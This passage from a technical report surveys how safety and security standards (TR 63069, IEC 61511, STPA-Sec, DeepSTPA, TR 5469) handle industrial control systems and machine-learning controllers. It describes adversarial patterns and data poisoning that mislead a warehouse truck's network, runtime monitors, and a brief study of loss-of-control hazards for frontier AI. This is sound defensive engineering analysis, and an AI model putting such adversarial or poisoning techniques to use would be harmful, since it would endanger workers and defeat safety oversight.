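PAS 63325, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC, 2020), turned the general guidance into requirements for particular stages in the life of an industrial automation and control system (IACS). A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement among national committees than a full standard and lasts at most four years. IEC withdrew PAS 63325 in January 2025. Gibson's slides describe the draft TS 63069 as a combination of PAS 63325 and TR 63069.

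PAS 63325 keeps the two existing lifecycles and adds points of coordination:

- **Management:** the organisation coordinates the two teams and controls changes, so that a new firewall rule, for example, also reaches the people responsible for the shutdown system.
- **Concept and risk assessment:** the teams set the scope, classify systems and devices, agree on risk criteria and resolve conflicts.
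- **Development:** the design covers the response to system failures and to security events. The two may need different responses, since restarting a crashed controller is reasonable after a fault but may destroy evidence or reload a tampered program after an attack.
- **Operation and maintenance:** suggested measures include joint monitoring of safety and security, routine inspection and control of modifications.
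- **Decommissioning:** this stage concerns both teams because removing a device can leave a hazard uncovered, and the discarded device may still hold passwords.

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, has firmer security requirements. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* compares the clauses. IEC 61508 states that developers "should" analyse the threats if they find an attack reasonably foreseeable, whereas IEC 61511 states that they "shall" carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. This assessment must describe the devices, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures taken, and must consider every phase from design to maintenance. The safety system must then be resilient against the identified risks.

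IEC 61511 refers to ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report from the International Society of Automation (latest edition 2024), for guidance on how to do this. The report follows the safety lifecycle that process engineers already use and shows where security work belongs in it. *Developing a Combined Lifecycle Management Approach for Both Functional Safety and Security* (Walkington and Sugavanam, 2019) cites an earlier edition's advice that a company's safety policy needs a cybersecurity strategy beneath it, with performance measurements for both. Gibson describes the ISA report as detailed but limited to systems under IEC 61511, and notes that the IEC committee heavily revised its own draft to align with the ISA report.

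### A locked-out operator

The draft TS 63069 defines a conflict as a system's failure to perform as required because safety measures and security countermeasures are not coordinated. TR 63069 provides for a trade-off analysis in such cases. It treats the safety and security risk assessments as parts of a higher-level assessment, where someone can weigh a safety loss against a security gain.

Suppose a chemical plant's operators must be able to start an emergency shutdown by hand within two minutes of an alarm, using a command on a workstation. The security assessment calls for a personal login there, with a certificate that expires every year and a lock after several failed attempts. If the certificate has expired when an alarm sounds, the operator cannot log in and the plant misses its two-minute requirement, even though each measure works as intended.

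A hard-wired shutdown button in the staffed control room is a better solution than removing the workstation's login or sharing an emergency password. The button needs no login and nobody can press it over a network, while the login still protects the program from unauthorized changes. An annex to PAS 63325 similarly calls for compensating physical measures in access control. Removing the login would let anyone who reached the workstation over the network operate it, which would violate the principle on protecting safety. A shared emergency password would be quick, but it is one of the bypasses that Hunter warns about.

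The safety engineer must then add the button and its wiring to the failure calculation, and the security engineer must check who can enter the room. The owner has to accept that an intruder there could now stop production, in exchange for a reliable shutdown. This solution works because stopping the plant is safe. If interrupting the process halfway were dangerous, the teams would have to make the login itself more dependable instead.

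Some conflicts between safety and security have more technical solutions. Malm and colleagues warn that encrypting measurement and control traffic, a normal precaution in an office, can prevent operators from seeing the state of the process. They recommend using cryptographic checks to detect altered messages without hiding their contents, and encrypting only configuration traffic, which does not have to arrive in real time.

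No analysis will foresee every conflict between safety and security, so Ian Verhappen, writing in Control Global, wants each organisation to have a default rule for conflicts that arise in the middle of the night. Verhappen would put safety first and rely on zones to contain an intruder. Putting security first relies on the safety system to protect the plant during an attack, which is risky if the attacker is targeting that system, as at Petro Rabigh.

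### Assumptions that each discipline makes

BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025), written by a panel from the British standards body's committee on measurement and control, describes 24 mistaken assumptions, each on its own card. Each card explains why the assumption matters, lists signs that an organisation is making it, and suggests what to do. The guide lists TR 63069 as useful literature, but several cards describe assumptions that the TR 63069 framework makes or comes close to making.

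The clearest case is the assumption of a perfect security boundary, with everything a system depends on inside it and every adversary outside. The panel objects that software-based systems always depend on suppliers and services beyond their owner's control. A security engineer who follows TR 63069 can allow for this with several layers of defence, but the framework tells the safety engineer to evaluate the safety functions as if the protection worked. A companion card rejects the habit of treating the other discipline's work as perfect, which the framework recommends to safety engineers.

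Two of the framework's three principles exist because safety and security measures interact. The panel goes somewhat further and wants the measures to reinforce each other, for example by using security monitoring to detect when a control system has drifted outside its design conditions.

The framework inherits only part of the mistaken assumption of determinism. According to the panel, designers tend to assume that a system behaves predictably except when components fail, at rates they can take from historical data. TR 63069 adopts the safety analysis of IEC 61508, whose hardware calculation relies on this assumption, but IEC 61508 also prescribes development methods against systematic failures.

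The card on a constant environment concerns physical conditions such as vibration and temperature, which the framework does not require to stay the same. Changes in the threats are a bigger problem for the framework. According to another card, designers cannot identify all threats before they start, and a security environment that was effective at commissioning may stop working when someone discovers a new flaw. TR 63069 has guidance on incidents, but it only helps once someone has noticed one. The panel advises investigators to consider an attack from the beginning, without waiting until they have ruled out every fault. Doing so might have shortened the two months between the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh.

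### Can engineers presuppose the protection?

Before TR 63069 appeared, critics had already attacked the assumption that countermeasures would be effective. In *"Protected" Environments*, Ladkin (2018) describes a controller in one building connected to a turbine in another by a cable with a few repeaters. Engineers who assume the environment is secure will add a checksum to catch accidental errors in the messages, but they have no reason to protect against deliberate changes, so an employee with access to a repeater could alter the messages. The cryptographic checks that Malm and colleagues recommend would reveal this. Ladkin asks whether anyone knows of a civilian safety-related system with an impenetrable environment, since a standard ought to reflect what industry can already do.

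In the 2019 message, Ladkin reduces the framework to four steps: assess the security risks and choose countermeasures, call the collection a security environment, analyse safety as if security were assured, and continue as usual. In Ladkin's view, the framework fails to require anyone to check the security assessment for completeness. The software engineer Martyn Thomas made a similar point in reply. In *IEC TR 63069*, Thomas (2019) reads the definition of a security environment as describing one with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. Everyone would like such an environment, Thomas argues, but the definition does not help anyone build one or prove that they have one.

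The objection has a simple numerical form. A safety calculation made under this assumption gives the probability of failure *while the security environment holds*. If that probability is p, and the environment is broken for a fraction q of the time, during which the function always fails, the overall probability of failure on demand is

(1 − q)p + q.

The shutdown channel calculated earlier had p = 0.0018, just inside its limit of 0.002. If an intruder disables the channel one per cent of the time, p rises to about 0.012, which is six times the limit and in the SIL 1 band instead of SIL 2.

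Hunter replies that no value of q can be defended, for much the same reasons that attack rates are hard to estimate. In such cases, fault-tree analysts assume that the element is certain to fail and rely on something else. Doing so here would remove the credit for every programmable safety function that an attacker might reach. Hunter quotes David Mentré, who asks how anyone could show that an interlocking is safe if an attacker may have overwritten its software. Hunter concedes that the wording was a compromise. On this reading, the "assumption" means that security specialists have first assured the safety team that the countermeasures are adequate.

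Separation also has practical advantages. Safety specialists understand the process and its controls, security specialists understand networks, and few people are expert in both. IEC 61511 requires companies to show that their safety staff are competent, which would be harder if each of them also had to judge attacks. Separation also helps with certification. Machine builders commonly rely on the published failure figures for certified communication equipment without recalculating them, and those figures would be of little use if every newly discovered vulnerability changed them. Walkington and Sugavanam, of the automation company ABB, want a single management process with common audits and training, but they too accept that safety risk can be quantified while security risk remains a qualitative judgement.

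These are good reasons for two teams to do separate analyses, but they do less to justify leaving the assumption unexamined. Ladkin prefers the approach of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, which requires a list of the threats and attackers that the protection covers. The safety claim would then hold only against the listed threats, and a reviewer could look for missing ones. This keeps the division of labour and adds little work beyond writing the list.

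Complete separation would also leave nobody responsible for resolving conflicting requirements. In another message from January 2019, Ladkin gives the example of an availability engineer who wants an airport terminal open at all hours, so that travellers can always reach the vending machines, and a security engineer who wants it open only when guards are on duty. Ladkin opposed a proposal to exclude security analysis from the next edition of IEC 61508. He suggested instead changing "should" to "shall" in two places, so that developers would have to analyse foreseeable threats and meet the resulting requirements.

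### Freezing the safety function

Patching creates a harder conflict than a locked workstation does because it recurs. When a supplier repairs a flaw in a shutdown controller, the plant can install the patch and invalidate its earlier tests, or keep the tested version and leave a known flaw in place. According to Gibson's slides, the problem arises because engineers can validate a safety design and then freeze it, whereas security deteriorates without patches.

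The framework allows a compromise in which the security team changes the protection around the controller, perhaps by blocking the vulnerable service at the firewall, and the safety team installs and tests the patch at the next planned shutdown. The BSI panel considers a static safety system behind an adaptive security shield unachievable as a general model, because maintaining security over time also restricts how engineers may design the safety system. The compromise is at least manageable for a conventional shutdown function, because the requirement to open the valve above 12 bar is the same before and after the patch, and engineers can trace which parts of the program changed and repeat the relevant tests.

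TR 63069 assumes that engineers can specify a safety function in advance and keep it unchanged while the security measures around it change. A neural network that makes the shutdown decision does not fit this assumption. Its developers cannot write down the correct response to every combination of sensor readings, so they have no complete requirement to test a new version against. Retraining the network to resist a newly discovered adversarial input may change many of its weights, and with them its responses to situations unrelated to the attack. Leaving it unchanged is not necessarily safe either, because the plant's operating conditions may drift away from those in the training data.

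## STPA-Sec: one hazard analysis for accidents and attacks

Under the IEC framework, safety and security engineers assess risks separately and exchange results. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed a single analysis for both. Its method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed for accidents. STPA-Sec uses no failure or attack rates, so it avoids the guesswork that attack-fault trees require.

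### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every component met its specification. When the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the touchdown sensors gave false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a car rental company near Seattle fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars carried on the local ferries would not start, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The security device caused this loss without any attacker or fault.

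A fault tree combines the failures of separate components. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if components behave the same way in the system as they do alone and no feedback loops connect them. They consider these assumptions reasonable for older electromechanical equipment but not for systems full of software. They also object to assigning probabilities to failures, since software and people do not fail at random. Such probabilities can mislead even for hardware. One manufacturer expected an aircraft battery to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

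Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback and must keep the process within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when control is inadequate. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides the controller into a process model, which holds its current beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which selects an action based on those beliefs. The lander's process model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft had landed, so the control algorithm did what it should do after a landing.

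### Four steps, applied to a warehouse vehicle

Suppose that a driverless truck carries pallets along aisles where people also work, and that a neural network sets its speed from camera images. (The truck and everything that happens to it are invented.)

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned will not accept. Here they are an injured person and damaged goods. Next come the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. VTT, a Finnish research institute, adds that designers must be able to eliminate or control it. "A worker steps into the aisle" is therefore not a hazard, because the truck's designers cannot prevent it. The main hazard is that the truck is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the truck must always be able to stop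 within the free distance ahead. If the truck takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, its stopping distance at speed v is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

With t = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², the truck needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 3.75 metres to stop from 3 m/s. If a person stands 3 metres ahead, the truck satisfies the constraint at 2 m/s but violates it at 3 m/s.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, with the controllers with the most authority at the top. An engineering team trains the network and releases new versions. A supervisor sets routes and a speed limit. The network sends speed commands to the motor and brakes. Feedback travels upwards, as camera images to the network, position reports to the supervisor, and incident reports to the engineers. The diagram shows functions rather than hardware, so the analyst can draw it before anyone has chosen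 a camera.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, which the analyst goes through in turn.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example: the network's command to slow down |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The truck approaches a person at 3 m/s and the network does not command it to slow down |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The network brakes hard with a tall, loose load, which may fall on someone nearby |
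| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command comes when the person is 3 metres away, but the truck needs 3.75 metres |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The truck speeds up again before the person has left the aisle |

The fourth step is to work out causal scenarios for each unsafe control action, here the missing command in the first row. The analyst considers the controller, its feedback, the path that carries the command and the process itself. A correct command may also have no effect, for instance because the brakes are worn. In one accidental scenario, a worker in dark overalls kneels to read a label on the bottom shelf. The training images show many people standing and walking but very few kneeling, so the network gives the same speed command as for an empty aisle. The camera works and the network behaves as trained. The engineers made the error earlier, when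 they collected images without any requirement about posture.

### What STPA-Sec changes

STPA-Sec keeps these steps. The team may call the dangerous states vulnerabilities instead of hazards and may add losses such as stolen data, but the main change is in the fourth step, where the team also looks for deliberate causes. In a malicious scenario for the truck, someone hangs a printed pattern at the end of the aisle. The pattern is an adversarial input that makes the network command full speed while it is in view, even with a worker standing in front of the truck. The unsafe control action is the same as with the kneeling worker, and again nothing has broken.

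Listing both scenarios together affects which remedy the team chooses. More training images of kneeling workers would help with the first scenario but probably do nothing about the second. A rule about what people may hang in the aisles would help with the second but probably not the first. A laser scanner that measures the free distance and limits the truck's speed through a separate circuit addresses both, because it does not use the camera image. The team then has to analyse the scanner too, since an attacker could cover it or alter its settings.

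Young and Leveson start from losses because a system's owner controls its design but knows little about attackers and has little control over them. The list of unacceptable losses is also shorter than the list of threats, which keeps growing. One well-enforced constraint can stop several threats, including an unsuspected insider. The cause of a disruption may also stay unknown for a long time, as it did at Petro Rabigh. There, the constraint that a safety controller must run only the program the engineers tested would have applied whether a fault or an intruder had changed the program.

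In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She argues that neither is the same as reliability and that security work focuses too much on protecting information and keeping intruders out.

Teams still need to consider threats when deciding how strong a defence should be, and STPA-Sec has no equivalent of the security levels in IEC 62443. Young and Leveson postpone considering threats rather than ignore them, so the analysis depends heavily on whether teams have enough guidance to find them at the fourth step.

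### Trials on a battery, a boat and a car key

Christoph Schmittner and colleagues tried STPA-Sec in 2016 on the battery management system of a hybrid car. Johnson and Kelly (2019) report in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that the top-down approach was most applicable in the concept phase but could not satisfy all the requirements of co-assurance by itself. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) lists the gaps that Schmittner's team found. The method gave little guidance on deliberate scenarios, left out data exchanges with no direct connection to control, and did not cover properties such as confidentiality. For example, a thief in the warehouse who copies the truck's video of the staff changes no speed command, so an analyst who follows the control loops may miss the theft.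 In response to the gaps, Schmittner's team added guide words to the fourth step, such as tampered feedback and deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

STPA-SafeSec, which Ivo Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017 and demonstrated on a power grid, maps the arrows in the abstract control structure to real components. The single arrow for "speed command" may represent a radio link, a switch and a cable, each with its own weaknesses. STPA-SafeSec supplies a list of attacks to check at the component level and adds security constraints to the safety constraints. The listed attacks affect integrity and availability, so confidentiality still gets less attention.

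In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) looked for a technique to fill the same gaps. They had already applied STPA and STPA-Sec to ReVolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous ship, and then added five threat-modelling techniques one at a time. Data flow diagrams, which show where information enters, moves and is stored, revealed five more threats than STPA-Sec alone, most of them related to missing encryption. Misuse cases revealed two more, attack trees and business process diagrams one each, and a modelling language for social interactions none.

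Torkildson and colleagues also did the security analysis before the safety analysis, reversing the usual order. They found further links that need encryption, such as the one between the remote control and the boat, and concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the team had already analysed the same boat and a second analysis would probably have produced new findings in either order.

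Yu et al. replaced the control structure with a diagram of functions that receive, process and send data. In their method, STPA-DFSec, the analyst asks what happens if each function does not run, runs under bad conditions or takes too long. They analysed a Bluetooth car key with both STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec and matched the results. One STPA-Sec scenario, malicious changes to the phone's software, corresponded to three in STPA-DFSec: someone bypasses the encryption, replaces the key or alters the algorithm. Conversely, one STPA-DFSec scenario could correspond to several in STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door use the same functions. An analyst can therefore use STPA-DFSec to locate the weak function and STPA-Sec to see which services depend on it.

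Yu et al. recommend using the two together. But they call the key a toy example, and they excluded random hardware failures and development errors, so their comparison provides no evidence about accidents.

Constraints from the two disciplines can also contradict each other, and STPA-Sec does not explain how the teams should share information to detect this, as Pereira, Hirata and colleagues point out in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*. In their approach, the safety team uses STPA and the security team uses a risk assessment guide from the US standards institute NIST. Both teams write their constraints in the same four-part form, so that a program can compare them: who acts, whether they must or must not, what they do, and in what situation. For a bank's revolving door with a metal detector, the teams wrote 12 safety constraints and 10 security constraints. The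 program found that one constraint required the guard to unlock the door in an emergency and another required the door to stay locked. This conflict is similar to that of the locked-out operator in the chemical plant, but the program found it while the door was still a concept. Pereira and colleagues resolved it by separating the lanes, so that the entry lane is blocked and people leave through a controlled exit lane.

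Three other methods combine safety and security without control loops. SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis Method) is a structured brainstorming session in which specialists from both fields work through guide words. Johnson and Kelly value the direct contact but warn that the sessions take a lot of time and assume that every participant is competent. In FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis), analysts record the vulnerabilities, threat agents, effects and attack probabilities for each component. They can therefore rank the results, which they cannot do with STPA-Sec, but they may miss dangerous interactions between components that are each secure. CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) uses diagrams of how people use and misuse a system. Yu et al. place it later in development than STPA-Sec because the diagrams require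 technical detail, and FMVEA requires even more. A team could sensibly use STPA-Sec on the truck before choosing its hardware, and FMVEA once it has a parts list.

### A process model that nobody can inspect

The first three steps of STPA work for a learned controller, because the analyst can judge whether a command is unsafe without knowing how the network produced it. The fourth step is harder, because the truck's network has a process model and a control algorithm only in a loose sense, spread over its weights. In the lander's software, by contrast, an analyst could look up the variable that represents "landed" and see which signals set it.

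The analyst also can't list every possible case for camera images, as Torkildson and colleagues did for the boat when they listed all combinations of the process variables and checked when each command would be unsafe. An analyst can list situations in human terms, such as a worker who stands, kneels or carries a box, but the network may respond to something not on the list, like a reflection on a wet floor. The scenario with the kneeling worker came from thinking about the training images, and nothing in the network pointed to it. The malicious scenario is even less specific, because an analyst could write it down for any camera-based network without learning whether such a pattern exists for this one or how much work it would take to find.

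*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Only five of them cover security as well as safety. The survey identifies two gaps. By its classification, all but two of the studies model only the system in operation, although a network's mistakes may originate in its data or training. Every study also treats the network as a single block.

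Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds two sets of control loops. One covers development, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, with the developers as controllers. The other covers the layers inside the network. Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and the system normally selects the action with the highest estimate. Conventional STPA shows that the component may not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA also shows that a developer may write an incomplete reward formula or choose wrong training settings, that a layer may extract too little information from its input, and that the estimated rewards may differ from the true ones.

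The development loops are the more convincing half. For the truck, "approve the training images" becomes a control action. It is unsafe if the engineers approve a set with too few kneeling workers or one whose labels an insider has changed, so the same analysis covers both careless data collection and data poisoning.

The layer-level findings are less useful. The finding that estimated rewards differ from true rewards applies to practically every network of this type, so it does not separate a safe network from a dangerous one. One of the resulting safety requirements is to train on stored past experience, which these networks normally do already. The layer loops also do not recover the process model, because an engineer who knows that a layer may lose information still does not know which people the truck will fail to detect.

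Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more complex and time-consuming. These are their own ratings, and the STPA results come from another group's analysis of a basic braking system. An analysis with more control loops will naturally identify more unsafe control actions, but the study did not test whether identifying them leads to a safer brake.

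### Work from 2025 and 2026

Another response is to treat the network as a black box and design controls around it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) assigns each constraint the designers want to enforce to at least one controller, such as a check on the model's output or a human supervisor. The analyst then repeats STPA with the new controller in the diagram, because a safeguard can also cause harm. The truck's laser scanner might stop it for every loose strip of plastic, and annoyed staff might then switch the scanner off.

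*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning. It argues that the steps map clearly to engineered components but must be reinterpreted for a control policy whose behaviour emerges from learning. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives causal scenarios a formal structure like the one unsafe control actions already have. This should help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers look for gaps. For example, the truck's team might have considered false feedback for one command but not for another. The structure doesn't provide missing information about the network.

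Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lets one diagram include people, teams, ordinary programs and agents built on language models as controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the hazard that a model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy. The resulting constraint is that the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. A warehouse could adopt the same rule and, if a new version of the network can drive faster, keep the old speed limit until the scanner can protect people at the higher speed.

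### Scenarios without likelihoods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Some of those comparisons come from MIT's own workshops for STPA users. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, however, describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents STPA as a complement to traditional techniques, useful for analysing the interactions between technical systems, people and procedures that AI makes more complex.

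The analysis needs a complement because it produces an unranked list. STPA considers the worst case, so the kneeling worker and the printed pattern have equal status, although one may occur every week and the other never. Yu et al. count this as a limitation of all STPA-based methods and suggest adding a scoring system from security practice. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism of the approach of Pereira and colleagues, which treats safety as a matter of control and not of how likely a breakdown is. To choose a safety integrity level for the scanner's speed limit, an engineer still needs to know how often people appear in front of the truck and how often the network fails to slow it down.

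The list also goes out of date. Johnson and Kelly find it unclear how the co-analysis methods they review could incorporate new threat information without re-evaluating the whole system. Several major security patches may appear before such an evaluation is finished. Retraining the truck's network would make the list outdated in the same way.

The scenarios do provide a plan for collecting evidence. Four of the papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues turned their STPA results into test cases. The truck's engineers could photograph kneeling workers in dark clothes at many distances and count how often the network fails to slow the truck. If it fails in 40 of 2,000 images, the measured failure rate for that situation is 2 per cent, which the engineers can use in a safety argument if the images resemble the real warehouse. They can also hire specialists to look for a pattern that deceives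 the network. Finding one would show that the attack is possible, but a month without finding one would show only that these specialists failed in that time.

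## How IEC 61508 is being opened to machine learning

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software tables cover artificial intelligence (AI) in a single row. The third edition is close to publication. Its 2025 draft would allow some learned components, under conditions that a separate working group is still writing.

### One row in the 2010 edition

IEC 61508's table of software architecture techniques includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which it grades as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use a technique graded "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. The entry concerns programs that diagnose and correct faults in a running system, not neural networks that perform the safety function itself.

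The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI addressed this in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Like TR 63069, TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. It notes that the AI row is under review and that some safety standards forbid AI outright.

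### Assumptions that learning breaks

Deleting the row would not make a neural network compliant, because the rest of the standard was written for software that somebody designed piece by piece. An annex to TR 5469 reviews each technique in the 2010 software tables. Most of the techniques apply to the libraries and machine code that run a network, just as they would to any other program, and nearly all the difficulties arise with the trained model.

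Another annex describes a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. An ordinary program turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. This protective stop is the platform's only safety function that uses machine learning.

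IEC 61508 expects developers to specify a safety function before they design it. For a robot, they could write "measure the distance to every obstacle to within 5 cm", but that does not define what an obstacle looks like in an image. The training images and the formula that scores the network's errors define that implicitly. If none of the images shows a glass door, the network may well measure the distance to the wall behind it, even though the specification contains no errors.

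Traceability also fails without separate written statements. An engineer should be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In a neural network, a requirement to detect people in wheelchairs leads to some of the training images, and through them to all of the weights at once. TR 5469 refers to standards for safety sensors, which break person detection into measurable parts, such as how many pixels must return a value within a given tolerance. This makes the network's output traceable, but not its internals.

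The branch tests in the 2010 tables are useful because a branch in a conventional program usually reflects two cases in a requirement. A neural network's instructions don't reflect such cases. Even an image of 100 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions, and all of them can pass through the same instructions.

Design review depends on modules small enough for a person to understand. For a neural network, TR 5469 suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. A smaller network is easier to analyse, but a reviewer still cannot read its behaviour from the weights. Heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a decision can help find mistakes, but they do not justify a safety claim, because an explanation of some layers may not hold once the other layers are taken into account.

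Local retesting is enough for many conventional patches, but not for retraining. Extra training images that address one hazard may weaken the response to another, so every retraining requires revalidation of the complete system, the most extensive option in IEC 61508's table on modifications.

Leaving the network unchanged also causes problems, because its surroundings may change. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, perhaps because a technician has fitted a sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. If the owner increases a machine's speed, for example, a distance that used to be safe becomes too short. A programmed threshold would also be out of date, but an engineer could find and correct it.

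### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by the AI's role, called the usage level, and by how well engineers can assure the AI.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system without making automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
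| B2 | Helps only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have segregated it |

The technology class describes the available methods. A Class I element can meet existing functional safety standards. A Class II element cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods, so it is unsuitable for levels A1 to C. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class. Only a level D system may keep learning in service.

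Different parts of one product can belong to different classes. The libraries that execute a network are usually Class I, while a deep network is more likely to be Class II or III. A component learned from data can still be Class I. If a simple formula is fitted to data and engineers can analyse and verify it, they can treat it like any other engineering knowledge.

Developers find the additional methods for Class II by following TR 5469's three-stage realization principle. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from that data and from people, and processing to produce outputs. For each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, break them down into topics, find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria. They then have to show through an overall argument, such as an assurance case, that meeting those criteria makes the risk acceptable.

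The warehouse robot's distance-estimating network is at level A1, because it is part of the protective stop and nobody confirms its output before the motor stops. Its weights are too complex to verify individually, so it cannot be in Class I. The annex lists properties such as robustness, interpretability and verifiability, with questions about each. For verifiability, the developers must decide what counts as a correct output, how to test combinations of conditions, and when they have tested enough. Methods exist for every property, so the network is in Class II under the annex.

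This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The criteria in the worked analysis include "test plans" and "statistical analysis" but set no thresholds for them, so a badly trained network could be Class II as easily as a well-trained one. The class also isn't linked to a safety integrity level. The question about robustness lists hardware, environmental factors, operational changes and ageing as causes of disturbed inputs, but not attackers. The annex applies robustness to the input and output stages but not to the training stage, where data poisoning would occur.

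The driverless truck from the STPA example shows how the system's design can change the usage level. If people's safety depends on the speed the truck's network selects, the network is at A1. If a laser scanner independently enforces a safe speed, the same network moves to level C. TR 5469 recommends this kind of redesign where engineers cannot easily say what the right output would be, as is common in reinforcement learning.

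Level C still requires attention because the network affects how often the scanner has to intervene. If a retrained network drives too fast towards people ten times as often as the old one, the scanner has to intervene ten times as often. If it fails on the same fraction of demands, there will be ten times as many hazardous events. A printed pattern that makes the network speed up would have a similar effect, so the scanner's safety calculation includes an assumption about security.

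### Adversarial inputs and protective measures

The clause on malicious inputs in TR 5469 distinguishes inputs that break the software, for instance by overflowing a memory buffer, from adversarial inputs, which leave the software working normally. Existing security standards such as IEC 62443 deal with the first kind, but according to the report, existing standards and good practice are insufficient for adversarial inputs.

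Adversarial inputs are a practical threat partly because they transfer, meaning that an input designed to mislead one network often misleads another with a different architecture. Many developers also start from publicly available networks, which attackers can study. Sensor noise and hardware faults may occasionally shift a network's output in the same way, so safety engineers have some reason to care about these weaknesses even without an attack.

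Developers should first evaluate how an attack would affect safety, taking into account the camera and any image processing before the network. TR 5469 suggests that protection may sometimes be unnecessary if the only people an attack could harm are those who could carry it out. That could apply to a hobbyist alone in a workshop, but in a warehouse the person who hangs up an adversarial pattern will usually not be the person the truck hits.

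The available countermeasures have a mixed record. In adversarial training, developers add misleading inputs, labeled with the correct answers, to the training data. Other methods try to detect or remove the disturbance before the input reaches the network, but two well-known ones, MagNet and Defense-GAN, failed in some later tests. Compressing or randomly resizing images helps only in some circumstances. To counter poisoning, developers are advised to check where data comes from, control who can change it and, if the network was trained on an outside company's computers, retrain it briefly on a protected data set.

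A good architecture is preferable to improving the network alone, according to TR 5469, which describes three arrangements:

- A detector watches for abnormal inputs or outputs and switches to a conventional backup, which may simply turn off the power. Detection is difficult because networks can be wrong and highly confident at the same time.
- A supervisor, in effect a runtime monitor, keeps the network's commands within a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the machine merely follows the limit and the network adds nothing.
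- Several networks do the same job, and the system combines or votes on their answers.

Voting works only if the networks fail independently, as with redundant hardware channels. If each of two networks misses one obstacle in 100, and a tenth of each network's misses are shared with the other, both miss the same obstacle about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once if their failures were independent. TR 5469 recommends diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to reduce this overlap. But an adversarial input that transfers from one network to the other removes the protection the second one provides.

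The clause covers only how to keep a system safe despite threats specific to AI, and leaves the control of malicious action to others. It also warns that measures against adversarial inputs can contradict safety requirements. For example, a filter that smooths out an attacker's pattern might also hide a thin cable in front of the robot. TR 5469 refers such conflicts to a higher-level assessment, much as TR 63069 does.

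### What the third edition admits

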